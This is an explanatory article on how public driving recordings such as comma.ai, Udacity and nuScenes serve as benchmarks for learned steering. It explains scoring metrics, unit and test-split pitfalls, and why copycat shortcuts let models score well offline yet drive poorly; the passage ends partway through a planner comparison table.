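# Public driving datasets as benchmarks for learned steering: what recorded driving can and cannot show about a car's real performance

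## What are the public driving datasets, and what is a steering model trained to do with them?

Learned steering uses a model trained on examples of human driving instead of hand-written rules about lane lines and bends. The model is usually a neural network, a program whose output depends on a large number of adjustable weights. The examples come from an ordinary car with a camera behind the windscreen and a logger on its electronics. While somebody drives, the camera takes perhaps twenty pictures a second and the logger stores the angle of the steering wheel. Since 2016, companies and universities have put such recordings online, and researchers have used them to compare steering models. A model scores better the closer its predictions come to what the driver did. It is harder to tell from a recording whether a model with a better score would also drive better.

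### Picture in, angle out

A recording can be used for training once each frame is labelled with the steering angle the driver was applying at that moment, as Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues explain in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021). For example, a frame from a gentle left-hand bend might have the label 4 degrees left. The frame is the network's input, and the label is the answer it should produce. An untrained network might output 1 degree right, an error of 5 degrees. The training program computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. After the program has repeated this on enough frames, the network's outputs resemble the driver's angles.

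In symbols, with frames x₁ … xₙ, recorded angles a₁ … aₙ and a network f with weights w, training looks for

w* = arg min Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), aᵢ)

where ℓ is a penalty for the gap, most often its square. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, use this form with one extra input, a navigation command such as "turn left at the next intersection". A picture of a junction doesn't show where the driver means to go.

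This is called behaviour cloning, the supervised training of a model to copy the action a human took in each recorded situation. George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, later summarised the idea in three lines in *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023) as gathering pairs of states and actions from human driving, training a model to map states to actions, and driving cars with it. In comma.ai's original version, the state was a camera image and the action was a steering angle, and a conventional feedback controller then turned the wheel to that angle. If a driver let the car drift towards the shoulder while reaching for a coffee, the basic training procedure treats the steering angles recorded in those seconds as correct answers, with nothing to mark them as a lapse.

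Not every steering model outputs the angle of the wheel. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, trained theirs to predict u, the inverse of the turning radius, which measures how tightly the car's path curves. They relate it to the wheel angle θ by an approximation:

θ = u · d · K · (1 + K_slip · v²)

Here d is the distance between the front and rear wheels, K is the steering ratio (how far the steering wheel turns for each degree at the road wheels), K_slip accounts for slip between tyre and road, and v is the speed. At low speed, a hypothetical but typical car with 2.7 metres between its axles and a 15-to-1 steering ratio needs about 4.6 degrees of steering-wheel angle to follow a bend with a 500-metre radius. With a 12-to-1 ratio, it would need only 3.7 degrees. So a network trained to predict steering-wheel angles learns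 one particular car's steering as well as how to follow the road.

Learned steering is much older than the public recordings. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau's ALVINN, at Carnegie Mellon University, used a small neural network to convert pixels into a steering direction on simple roads with few obstacles. In 2016, NVIDIA got a larger network, later known as PilotNet, to follow lanes in a real car. It was a convolutional network, the type that had become dominant in image recognition. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2016) trace this line of work in *End-to-end Learning of Driving Models from Large-scale Video Datasets*.

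### Scoring a recording and letting the model drive

Offline evaluation, also called open-loop evaluation, scores a model's predictions on a fixed recording, so the model's output never changes what happens next. Suppose a trained network is tested on an hour of driving that it did not train on, and at one frame it outputs 3 degrees right where the driver held 4 degrees left. The program records an error of 7 degrees and moves to the next frame, which still shows the car in its lane because a human was steering.

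In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives a simulated or real car, so each action changes the next picture. If the same network steers 3 degrees right on the same left-hand bend, the car moves towards the outside of the curve. The next picture shows the lane line closer, and the network has to produce its next angle from there. The evaluation scores how the car behaves. Codevilla and colleagues, who call this online evaluation, measured the share of trips the car completed, how far it got towards its destination, and the kilometres between infractions such as collisions or driving on the sidewalk.

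The second set of numbers is closer to what people want to know, but it is harder to get. Codevilla and colleagues consider a fleet of physical cars the ideal test but impractical for the vast majority of researchers. Ul Haq and colleagues add that testing a network in a real operating environment is slow and often dangerous, so most such testing happens in simulators. Their own study of a little over 700 scenarios, counting both kinds of test, still took around 350 hours of simulation.

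Using a public recording takes only a download and some computing time. Two laboratories can run different networks on exactly the same frames, with the same traffic and the same glare on the windscreen, which no pair of road tests can provide. If a student's network makes a steering error that would have put a car in a ditch, the student loses only an afternoon's work. In *driving datasets*, sullyfchen publishes dashcam images with steering labels and tells users that "under NO circumstance" should anyone pilot a car with software trained on them.

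Habit also played a part, because many of the people who took up learned steering came from computer vision, where scoring an algorithm against a fixed, annotated dataset was already standard practice. Suitable data was scarce, though. Plenty of public datasets had images of roads, but few paired them with the driver's controls, as Chen, Palanisamy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning On-Road Visual Control for Self-Driving Vehicles with Auxiliary Tasks*. They used one of the few that did, from comma.ai.

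### The comma.ai release of 2016

On 3 August 2016 comma.ai published online 7.25 hours of driving recorded by its own test car. Hotz announced the release in a Reddit post, which Electrek's *comma.ai releases 7 hours of self-driving car data* quoted at length. He challenged Tesla, Google, Cruise and Zoox to release their own data. He also told readers they should be able to use the files to replicate "our initial Bloomberg experiments", the company's test drives in Nevada with a Bloomberg journalist.

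*Learning a Driving Simulator* (Santana and Hotz, 2016) describes the technical details of comma.ai's dataset. A single camera in the windscreen of one 2016 Acura ILX recorded the road at 20 frames a second. The company released 11 videos, with each frame cropped to the middle 160 by 320 pixels. It also released logs of the steering angle, speed, GPS position, gyroscope readings and other signals. The sensors ran at different rates, so comma.ai interpolated their readings to 100 per second, five for every video frame, and supplied an index that matches readings to frames. At 20 frames a second, 7.25 hours of video should contain 522,000 frames, and Kim and Canny counted 522,434.

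The repository's introduction, *the people's comma* by Biasini, Hotz and colleagues, describes the driving as "largely highway". It mentions 10 clips but lists 11, with file names dated from 30 January to 8 June 2016. Kim and Canny describe the footage as Californian, with some urban roads and both day and night driving. The dataset takes up 80 gigabytes unpacked, though TWIML's *Self-Driving Car Startup Comma.ai Releases Video and Sensor Dataset* already called it small.

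In the accompanying paper, Santana, then an intern at the company, and Hotz trained a network to predict the next frame of video from the preceding frames, speeds and steering angles. The steering angle was therefore an input, not something the network learned to predict. They wanted a simulator learned from footage, where they could test plans without hand-coding the physics of a road, and they left control inside that simulator for future work. The predicted video kept the structure of the road even after 100 frames, but when they started it on a curve, the lanes quickly straightened out.

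Biasini and colleagues provided code for two example experiments "to show possible ways to use this dataset", one of which was a steering angle predictor modelled on NVIDIA's. In the instructions, *Steering Angle model*, the user starts one program that serves training frames in batches of 200 and another that serves validation frames, trains the network, and opens a viewer that shows the predicted path in green and the driver's actual path in blue. The goal is to make the green path match the blue one. "Once you get that you have a self-driving car," the text continues, and the next step is to find some funding. This is surely at least half a joke, but anyone who reads a low steering error as evidence of good driving has to believe some version of the claim that matching the driver's path is enough.

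Two papers can both report a steering error on the comma.ai dataset but use rather different parts of it. Chen and colleagues wanted steady daytime highway driving, so they discarded the night footage and the traffic jams below 10 miles an hour. That left about 2 hours, from which they used 130,000 frames for training and 20,000 for testing. Kim and Canny kept the night driving and removed only the frames in which the car had practically stopped.

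### The other recordings

comma.ai soon had company. The online-education firm Udacity set out to build an open-source self-driving car with code from students around the world, and published its recordings as part of the effort; Udacity (2016) put them under the permissive MIT licence. The project's overview by Udacity also lists many networks trained to predict steering angles. Ul Haq and colleagues took three networks from Udacity's public challenge for their own experiments, and noted that the real test recordings contained nothing but sunny weather.

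Xu and colleagues wanted varied driving data, so their Berkeley DeepDrive Video dataset (BDDV) combines dashcam footage from many drivers and makes of car with readings from a smartphone's GPS and motion sensors. A phone can't record the angle of a steering wheel, so the group trained a model to predict the car's future motion instead, either as a coarse choice (straight, stop, left turn, right turn) or as a direction of travel. They left converting that motion into commands for a particular car to later work.

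comma.ai's second release had yet another purpose. Schäfer, Santana and colleagues (2018), in *A Commute in Data*, collected repeated trips along the same 20 kilometres of California's Highway 280 in a Honda Civic and a Toyota RAV4, because they wanted to develop mapping and satellite-positioning methods. The logs happen to include the steering angle from the cars' internal data network, so the recordings can serve for steering too. The dataset's page, *comma2k19*, gives the licence as MIT, whereas the 2016 release allows only non-commercial use.

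Among newer releases, Learning to Drive (L2D) is the closest to the original exercise. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school*, from March 2025, describes data collected over three years from 60 identical electric cars operated by driving schools in 30 German cities. Each car had six cameras and logged the steering angle and pedals. Both instructors and learners drove the cars, and the recordings include the learners' mistakes. Yaak also invited researchers to submit models for closed-loop tests in its cars, with a safety driver, starting in the summer of 2025. NVIDIA's *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models*, updated in May 2026, says the company's Physical AI dataset includes driving from 25 countries.

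| Dataset | Size | Roads | Signals besides video | Licence | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai (2016) | 7.25 hours | Mostly highway, California | Steering angle, speed, GPS | CC BY-NC-SA 3.0 | Santana and Hotz; Biasini and colleagues |
| Udacity (2016) | About 8 hours in Kim and Canny's selection | Urban, California, daytime | Steering angle, speed, GPS | MIT | Kim and Canny; Udacity |
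| BDDV (2016) | Over 10,000 hours announced | City, highway and rural, several US cities | Phone GPS and motion sensors; no wheel angle | Public release | Xu and colleagues |
| comma2k19 (2018) | 33 hours | 20 km of one California highway | Steering angle, wheel speed, radar, GPS | MIT | Schäfer and colleagues; *comma2k19* |
| L2D (2025) | Over 5,000 hours planned | 30 German cities | Steering angle, pedals, speed, GPS | Apache 2.0 | Yaak; *LeRobot goes to driving school* |
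| NVIDIA Physical AI (2026 figures) | 1,727 hours | 25 countries | Lidar and radar | NVIDIA's own terms | NVIDIA |

Announced dataset sizes tend to be larger than what can be downloaded. Xu and colleagues announced 10,000 hours, but their first experiments used 26,839 clips of roughly 40 seconds, or about 300 hours. Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, puts the released Berkeley video at 100,000 clips and 1,100 hours. L2D also seems smaller than announced. At its 10 samples a second, 5,000 hours would make 180 million rows of data, but its page on the sharing site Hugging Face, which showed an update from May 2026, listed between 10 and 100 million. If each row is one time step, that is under 2,800 hours.

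A dataset's licence can matter as much as the hours of driving it contains. NVIDIA lets licensees use one version of its dataset, *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, only for internal development of automated vehicles and driver assistance "using NVIDIA technology".

Not every new release is meant to be large, either. Waymo, the robotaxi company, built the dataset in *WOD-E2E* (2025) from situations that occur less than 0.03% of the time in daily driving. Its 4,021 segments total about 12 hours, less than twice what comma.ai recorded with one Acura.

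## How is a steering model scored on a recording?

Once a network has produced an angle for every frame of a test recording, there are two lists of numbers to compare: the driver's angles a₁ … aₙ and the network's angles â₁ … âₙ. Researchers usually reduce them to one or both of two averages. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gap:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − âᵢ|

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap:

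RMSE = √( (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² )

One frame with a 10-degree error counts as much as ten frames with 1-degree errors under mean absolute error (MAE), and as much as a hundred under root mean square error (RMSE). *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies* (Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer, 2017) uses RMSE because large errors are particularly undesirable in steering. Ul Haq and colleagues mostly used MAE because it is easier to read as an angle.

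RMSE can't be lower than MAE on the same predictions, and a wide gap between them means that a few frames had very large errors. *Data-Driven Steering Dynamics Modeling and Steering Angle Tracking Control for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Simpore, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap for a network that predicted the next steering angle of a stationary Nissan Leaf from sensor readings, without a camera. Its MAE was 0.134° and its RMSE was 0.729°. The network was very accurate most of the time but made a few large errors when somebody turned the wheel quickly back and forth.

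NVIDIA had scored its network on the road by the share of driving time without a human takeover. Chi and Mu (2017), in *Deep Steering*, objected that this measure treats a prediction 1° from the driver's angle the same as one 20° away. Angle error reflects the size of the miss in every frame, but MAE and RMSE don't depend on the order of the frames. A model that is always 2° too far left has an MAE and RMSE of 2°, and so does a model that flips between 2° too far left and 2° too far right twenty times a second, although a passenger would notice the difference.

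Eraqi and colleagues therefore added a smoothness measure, which they called whiteness. It is the average squared rate of change of the predicted angle:

W = (1/n) Σ (dâ/dt)²

A lower whiteness score (W) means smoother steering. Giving a network a memory covering five seconds of video reduced its RMSE only from 17.77° to 16.01°, but reduced W from 39.1 to 9.7. Whiteness needs an accuracy score beside it because its formula doesn't include the driver's steering angles, so a model that holds the wheel still for the whole trip gets a perfect W of zero.

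### The model that never turns

That motionless model can also score surprisingly well on accuracy. In a hypothetical recording of 100 frames, the driver holds 0° for 95 frames and 20° for the other five. A model that always predicts 0° makes no error on the straight and a 20° error on each of the five frames in the bend. Its MAE is 5 × 20 / 100 = 1.0°, and its RMSE is √(5 × 400 / 100) = 4.47°. Another model follows the bend but is 1.2° too far left on every frame, so its MAE and RMSE are both 1.2°.

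| Model | MAE | RMSE | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0° | 1.0° | 4.47° | 0 |
| Always 1° (the average angle) | 1.9° | 4.36° | 0 |
| Always 1.2° too far left of the driver | 1.2° | 1.2° | 1 |

The model that never turns has the lowest MAE of the three. The constant angle with the lowest MAE is the median of the driver's angles, which is about zero on any recording where the car mostly goes straight. The constant angle with the lowest RMSE is the mean, which the five frames in the bend raise to 1°. Both constant models still have a high RMSE because they miss the bend.

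Real recordings also consist mostly of frames with small wheel angles. When Chi and Mu tried keeping only the Udacity training frames with a wheel angle of at least 12°, along with their neighbouring frames, the training set shrank from 404,916 frames to 67,714.

The choice of penalty during training has a similar effect. Wan, Song and Lu (2021), in *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control*, trained the same network with absolute errors and then with squared errors as the penalty, on a dataset called LiVi-Set. With absolute errors, the predictions stayed closer to zero, with a standard deviation of 5.34, against 12.97 with squared errors. Yet they were within 5° of the driver's angle on 66.3% of frames, against 56.3% with squared errors. Wan and colleagues then used a penalty that multiplies each frame's error by a factor that grows with the driver's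 angle, so that mistakes in bends count more. This raised the standard deviation to 14.73 and the share of frames within 5° to 67.0%.

A steering error is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the error of a model that always goes straight on the same frames. On the Udacity test recording, Chi and Mu found that always predicting zero gave an RMSE of 0.2077, in the dataset's own units. Their version of NVIDIA's PilotNet, a network that had become famous for steering a real car, got 0.1604, which is less than a quarter lower. Their own network did much better, at 0.0637. Always predicting the average angle of the training recordings gave 0.2098, slightly worse than predicting zero, presumably because the test drive had a different average.

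Another option is to build the baseline into the score. *Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras* (2025) gives RMSE together with explained variance:

EVA = 1 − Var(â − a) / Var(a)

Explained variance is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that always predicts the mean. *A Unified Perception-Language-Action Framework for Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows why this measure is useful. Its model scores only 0.537 for steering on R², a close relative of explained variance, despite a seemingly good MAE of 2.52°. Its R² for speed is 0.923. A low MAE is least reassuring at large steering angles, which the model tends to underestimate.

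Explained variance has its own flaw. It ignores constant errors, because the formula uses the variance of the errors, which is zero when the error is constant. In the last row of the table above, the model that always steers 1.2° too far left therefore gets a perfect score of 1. It makes sense to report RMSE as well, as the event-camera paper does.

The lack of a baseline can matter a lot on highway footage. Yordanov, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Optimizing Deep Learning-Based Lane Detection and Steering*, trained a network on simulated roads and tested it on comma.ai's recordings. On a mostly straight stretch, where the driver's angle stayed between −2.5° and 2.5°, they report an average error of 1.6° and describe the network as following a similar steering pattern. They don't give the error for always going straight. If the driver's angles were spread evenly over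 that range, it would be 1.25°. Drivers on straight roads mostly steer close to zero, so the true figure is probably even lower, and the network may well have done worse than always going straight.

### Degrees of what?

A steering angle can be measured at the steering wheel or at the front tyres, and the angle at the steering wheel is larger by a factor equal to the car's steering ratio. Eraqi and colleagues measured their errors at the steering wheel. They defended an RMSE of just under 20° as an achievement, arguing that modern steering ratios run from 12:1 to 20:1, so 20° at the steering wheel is only about 1° at the tyres. That is correct for a ratio of 20:1, but at 12:1 the error at the tyres is about 1.7°.

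Even a 1° error at the tyres is large at speed. If a car with 2.7 metres between its axles held that error for one second at 90 km/h, it would end up about two metres to the side, ignoring tyre slip. This does not predict what the model would do, because an RMSE averages many different errors. But it does suggest that converting the RMSE to tyre degrees makes it look more harmless than it is.

The angle comma.ai recorded is almost certainly that of the steering wheel, as Eraqi reads it, but Yordanov and colleagues took it to be the angle of the tyres and used a ratio of 15.3:1 to convert between the two. Tyres turned by 2.5° would take a car like comma.ai's around a bend with a radius of roughly 60 metres, and a mostly straight highway has no bends that tight. If 2.5° is the steering-wheel angle, the radius is over 900 metres.

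Other datasets add further variations. *Enhancing Steering Estimation with Semantic-Aware GNNs* (2025) uses the KITTI driving recordings and derives the angle from how the car moved:

Θ = arctan(L · ψ̇ / v)

L is the distance between the axles, ψ̇ is the rate at which the car's heading changes, and v is its speed. The result is a tyre angle in radians. The nuScenes labels are also in radians, and *DataS^3* (2025) gives their range as −7.7 to 6.3. Since 7.7 radians is 441°, more than a full turn, these must be steering-wheel angles. An error of 0.05 radians is about 2.9° of steering-wheel rotation in nuScenes. In the KITTI experiment it is 2.9° at the tyres, which would take roughly 40° of steering-wheel rotation.

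The steering angles in the Udacity road recordings are small numbers without a stated unit. Ul Haq and colleagues treat them as normalised values between −1 and 1, where 1 means 25°, but say in a footnote that they took this reading from earlier work and found no documentation for it. If that reading is right, the RMSE of 0.048 that Udacity published for Komanda, a leading entry in its steering challenge, equals 1.2°.

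The conversion at 25° per unit is doubtful. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks*, ran Komanda's code on the same test recording and got an RMSE of 2.72, evidently in degrees. If Udacity's 0.048 is in radians, it equals 2.75°, which is nearly the same result. Radians therefore seem much more likely, and every Udacity error converted this way would then be too small by a factor of 2.3. The ranking of the models is the same either way.

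### Near-copies in the test set

A model should be tested on frames it didn't train on, but with video this is not enough. At 20 frames a second, a car doing 90 km/h moves 1.25 metres between one frame and the next, so the two pictures and the driver's steering angles are almost identical. If a researcher picks 5% of all frames at random for the test set, more than 99% of those test frames will have an immediate neighbour in the training set. A network could get a low error by recognising the neighbour and repeating its angle, without having learned to steer on a new road.

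Simpore and colleagues, whose steering data had 100 readings a second, trained on the first 85% of the session and tested on the rest. They warned that a random split would have inflated the accuracy.

Holding out continuous chunks of video removes most of the near-copies, but the test chunks still come from the same trips as the training data. Eraqi and colleagues criticised an earlier study for setting aside random chunks that made up 5% of each comma.ai file. They argued that the training and test data were too closely correlated, which made steering prediction "a much easier problem". They instead held out the first and third of the eleven video files, about an hour of driving, so that the test data came from different places, times of day and driving conditions.

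comma.ai never settled the matter by publishing a split of its own. Hou and colleagues note that the dataset has no official partition, and they used a random continuous chunk of 5% from each file, the very approach that Eraqi had criticised the year before. An average file lasts about 40 minutes, so an average chunk is two minutes long, with training footage from the same drive on either side (or on one side, if the chunk falls at an end). The sun is in the same place and the windscreen has the same dirt on it. To their credit, Hou and colleagues released their partition, and they left out Kim and Canny's comma.ai results because a comparison across different splits would have been unfair.

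Splitting by whole trips also has a drawback, since the test set may contain only a few situations. Udacity's official test recording, which is separate from the training drives, has 5,614 frames, or under five minutes of video. In a test that short, one awkward bend or patch of glare could determine which of two good models scores better.

### The published scores

Researchers also discard frames before scoring. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-end Multi-Modal Multi-Task Vehicle Control*, removed frames recorded below 4 metres a second, because steering angles tend to be much larger when a car has almost stopped. Hou and colleagues set the limit for comma.ai at 15 metres a second, or 54 km/h, to remove what they call erroneous steering readings. Discarding even a few frames can greatly change the RMSE. If a model is 100° off on just 1% of frames, say while the car turns out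 of a car park, those frames alone push its RMSE to at least 10°.

The table collects results from 2017 to 2024. Where a row names several models, the errors and inputs follow the same order.

| Recording | Models | Error | Test frames | Inputs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai | Simple network; network with memory | RMSE 23.30°; 14.93° (steering wheel) | Two whole files | One image; 5 seconds of images | Eraqi and colleagues |
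| comma.ai | Komanda; FM-Net | MAE 1.47; 0.70. RMSE 1.84; 0.98 (apparently degrees) | 5% chunk of each file, at least 15 m/s | Image clips; image clips and its own earlier outputs | Hou and colleagues |
| comma.ai | Network trained in simulation | Average error 1.6° (straight road); 5° (sharper turns) | Two selected stretches | One image | Yordanov and colleagues |
| Udacity | Always zero; PilotNet; Deep Steering | RMSE 0.2077; 0.1604; 0.0637 (probably radians) | Official 5,614 | None; one image; 15 images and its own earlier outputs | Chi and Mu |
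| Udacity | Komanda; FM-Net | MAE 1.86; 1.62. RMSE 2.72; 2.35 (apparently degrees) | Official 5,614 | Image clips; image clips and its own earlier outputs | Hou and colleagues |
| Udacity | Autumn; Chauffeur; Komanda | RMSE 0.049; 0.092; 0.058 (probably radians) | Official 5,614 | Images only | Ul Haq and colleagues |
| Udacity | PilotNet; multi-task network | MAE 4.26°; 1.26° | Part of 20 minutes of clips, at least 4 m/s | One image; one image, plus past speeds for predicting speed | Yang and colleagues |

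The safest comparisons are within a row, where one team tested different models on the same frames. Even there, the inputs can differ. A model that also receives the car's past steering or speed can use them to predict steering, so its error doesn't measure only how well it uses the image.

The three rows that use Udacity's official test recording are roughly comparable, provided the small numbers are in radians. Chi and Mu's best result in the table is then about 3.6°, compared with 2.35° for FM-Net, built by Hou and colleagues. Yang's 1.26° is an MAE from a smaller selection of clips with the slow driving removed, so it can't be ranked with the others. The same network reached 0.17° on the team's own recordings from San Jose, so changing only the dataset cut its error to about a seventh.

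The best RMSEs from Eraqi and Hou on comma.ai, published about a year apart, differ by a factor of fifteen, but these numbers don't show how much of the difference is progress. The two teams used different splits, speed limits and networks, and neither ran its model on the other's test frames. Neither team published the error of an always-straight model on its test set, which would at least have shown how hard each set was.

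Small improvements are somewhat doubtful even when models are tested on identical frames. When Ul Haq and colleagues tested publicly available models from the Udacity challenge, they couldn't reproduce the published scores. Komanda's RMSE was 0.058 instead of 0.048, and Chauffeur's was 0.092 instead of 0.058. They attribute this to different versions of Python and its libraries, which Udacity hadn't specified. If they are right, the change in software versions raised Komanda's RMSE by 21%, while FM-Net's advantage over Komanda in MAE on the same recording is 13%.

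### Who still uses these recordings?

New scores on the 2016 road recordings seem to have become rare. Wizwand's *Steering angle prediction on Comma.ai custom partition (test)*, an automated results tracker, has no entry later than the 2018 figures from Hou and colleagues. It covers only that partition, so it would not include work like Yordanov's December 2024 test. The newer steering experiments mentioned above use other real footage, such as KITTI and nuScenes.

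The name Udacity still appears regularly, but it now often refers to the company's driving simulator. Researchers record their own datasets by driving a virtual car around the simulator's two tracks. *QDCNN* (2025) did this with steering values between −1 and 1, and *Spiking Neural Networks with Continual Learning for Steering Angle Regression* did so in April 2026. For *FLUID* (2026), the researchers drove the simulator by hand for about 50 minutes and collected 15,647 images. They report the mean squared error rather than its root, so an error of 0.01 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.1. None of these results can be compared with the Udacity scores in the table, which are based on recordings from a real car on Californian roads.

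## How can a model score well without using the road ahead?

A program can score well by ignoring the pictures and repeating the last recorded steering angle, because the angle changes little between frames. Suppose a driver enters a bend by turning the wheel steadily from 0° to 20° over two seconds. A camera that takes twenty pictures a second records 40 frames in that time, so the angle changes by half a degree per frame. The program would be half a degree off while the wheel is turning and exactly right while the driver holds it still. Its mean absolute error (MAE) over a whole trip would be a small fraction of a degree, which would look excellent beside the published scores of camera models.

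When the same program steers the car, the last angle is the program's own previous output instead of the driver's. If the program starts on a straight road with the wheel at 0°, it keeps outputting 0°, twenty times a second, and leaves the road at the first bend.

Training can produce such a program by accident. If the previous angle is among a network's inputs, copying it is the easiest way to remove most of the training error, and the small error that remains does little to train the network to recognise bends. This can happen even if the network never receives the angle, because it can estimate roughly how far the driver had turned the wheel from how far the view swings sideways between two successive frames. Testing on separate trips removes near-copies from the test set, but it doesn't solve this problem, because human drivers steered just as smoothly on those trips.

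### More information, worse driving

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described the general form of this failure. In their illustration, a camera films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these pictures can get a low error by braking whenever the light is on. Once it drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. If someone covers the dashboard, the same network has to learn from the pedestrian in the road instead, and it drives well.

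The problem arises because the previous moment affects both the present picture and the driver's present action. Some things in the picture therefore go along with the action without causing it. A network that only predicts recordings can use them safely, but one that drives has to get a different quantity right:

p(A | do(X))

This is the probability that the driver takes action A if somebody sets the picture's contents, X, by hand. For example, if a mechanic wired the brake light to stay on, that wouldn't make the driver brake.

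De Haan and colleagues trained networks to copy skilled play in simple control tasks and video games, with and without the player's previous action as an input. In Pong, they printed that action on the screen as a number. The networks given the number had a lower error on held-out play but scored worse when they played the game.

Their evidence from driving comes from experiments by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. These compared two networks that were identical except that one also received the car's past positions. The network with this history predicted held-out driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). When it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3. It also had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, but the standard deviations were 5.7 and 2.6, so the collision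 counts are weak evidence on their own.

de Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy in two steps. They trained one network while randomly switching its inputs off, so that it learned to act on any subset of them. Then they let it act with different subsets, and kept the one that earned the most reward. In the simple control tasks this took only tens of attempts. But somebody has to let the network act, or ask an expert what to do in new situations, so a recording alone is not enough. They had not yet tried the method on realistic driving.

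### Copycats

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), Wen, Lin and colleagues narrowed the cause to the previous action and called the result the copycat problem. They expected it wherever actions change slowly and the network can recover past actions from its inputs. In their example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates. Copying the previous action gives the right answer in every frame but one, but a car that drives this way never sets off. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) had already identified this failure in simulated driving and called it the "inertia problem".

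The same group then gave a rough condition for when training favours copying. In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), Wen, Lin and colleagues write it as an inequality, which in simplified notation is

E > ε

Here ε is the share of frames at which past actions fail to predict the next one, with each failure counted as an error of 1. E is the average error, on the same recording, of the network that would drive best. If the driver waits 30 seconds at the light and the camera takes 20 frames a second, ε is about 1/600. Even a very good driver won't match another driver's use of the pedals that closely, so the copying network gets the lower error.

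To make those rare failures count for more in training, they first trained a small network to predict each action from past actions alone. Where its predictions were wrong, something on the road had probably made the driver react, so they gave those frames more weight when they trained the driving model. In the driving simulator CARLA, this improved the driving but slightly raised the average error on held-out recordings, so choosing between the two models by that error would have favored the one that drove worse.

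Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, tried a different design. One part of their network looks at past frames but learns to predict only how much the action will change, so it gains nothing from remembering the previous action. Another part combines this with the current frame to choose the action. Both groups counted completed trips in CARLA's heaviest traffic:

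| Experiment | One frame | Several frames | Several frames plus remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues (2021), car's speed included | 42.7% | 33.0% | 43.4% |
| Wen and colleagues (2021), no speed input | 9.2% | 25.7% | 36.8% |
| Chuang and colleagues, no speed input | 13.1% | 34.1% | 52.0% |

The strange result is in the first row, where extra frames made the driving worse. In the other two rows they helped a lot, because a single picture doesn't show how fast anything is moving. So past frames are useful even to a network that partly copies, and the remedies keep more of the benefit. But even the best network in the table still failed on almost half its trips.

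Chuang and colleagues also devised a test for copying that works on recordings. They took moments when the car was moving and the network's output was to keep going, then replaced all the past frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. The ordinary several-frame network's output changed to stopping in 40.9% of cases, although the current frame was the same. With the remedy, the figure was 16.2%. A frozen history is an odd input and might lead a good network to stop too, but the 40.9% rate suggests that the ordinary network depends heavily on past motion.

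Simpler remedies did less. Randomly hiding past frames during training raised completed trips only from 33.0% to 34.0% in the 2021 experiment with speed included. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) has the network make a rough estimate from the latest frame alone before it uses earlier ones. Researchers don't fully agree on the cause. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) mentions a dissenting view that the cause is distribution shift, in which the network's own actions lead it into unfamiliar situations. The paper describes the problem as unsolved under either name, and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one form of it works for another.

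### The planners on nuScenes

The best-known case of this shortcut on real recordings involves nuScenes, a public dataset of about 1,000 scenes from Boston and Singapore, most of them 20 seconds long. Researchers use it to test planners, networks that output the car's path for the next three seconds instead of a steering angle. The usual score is displacement error, often labelled L2, which is the average distance in metres between the predicted and recorded positions:

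L2 = (1/T) Σ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖

In early 2023, leading planners such as UniAD and VAD used camera images to detect other vehicles and map the road before choosing a path. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) describes AD-MLP, a network that uses no camera images. It receives 21 numbers. Twelve describe the car's last four positions and headings, six give its velocity and acceleration, and three encode a command to turn left, go straight or turn right. The network has three layers and roughly 283,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards. Its displacement error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD.

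The command reveals a little about the path the model has to predict, because Zhai and colleagues followed common practice and set it to "left" or "right" if the recorded car moved more than two metres sideways in the next three seconds. But VAD also received a command, and AD-MLP's error was still 0.35 metres without one. With only the past positions, its error was 0.97 metres, so most of the accuracy came from velocity and acceleration.

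Zhai and colleagues also list UniAD at 1.03 metres, but that figure was averaged differently and exaggerates UniAD's deficit. *MOVER* (2026), a planner paper, gives UniAD 0.69 metres under VAD's averaging method. AD-MLP's collision rate was slightly worse than VAD's, at 0.19% against 0.14%, a difference of two or three samples out of 4,819. Zhai and colleagues called AD-MLP "an impractical toy" and never proposed putting it in a car.

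In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues objected to AD-MLP's use of past positions, which came from a human driver and which the planners in the comparison didn't use. Their own version, Ego-MLP, keeps only the command and the ego status (the car's velocity, acceleration and yaw angle). They scored it with the same code as the camera planners and added a measure of how often the predicted path hits the edge of the road.

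| Planner | Displacement error | Collisions | Hits road edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed, no camera | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no camera | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
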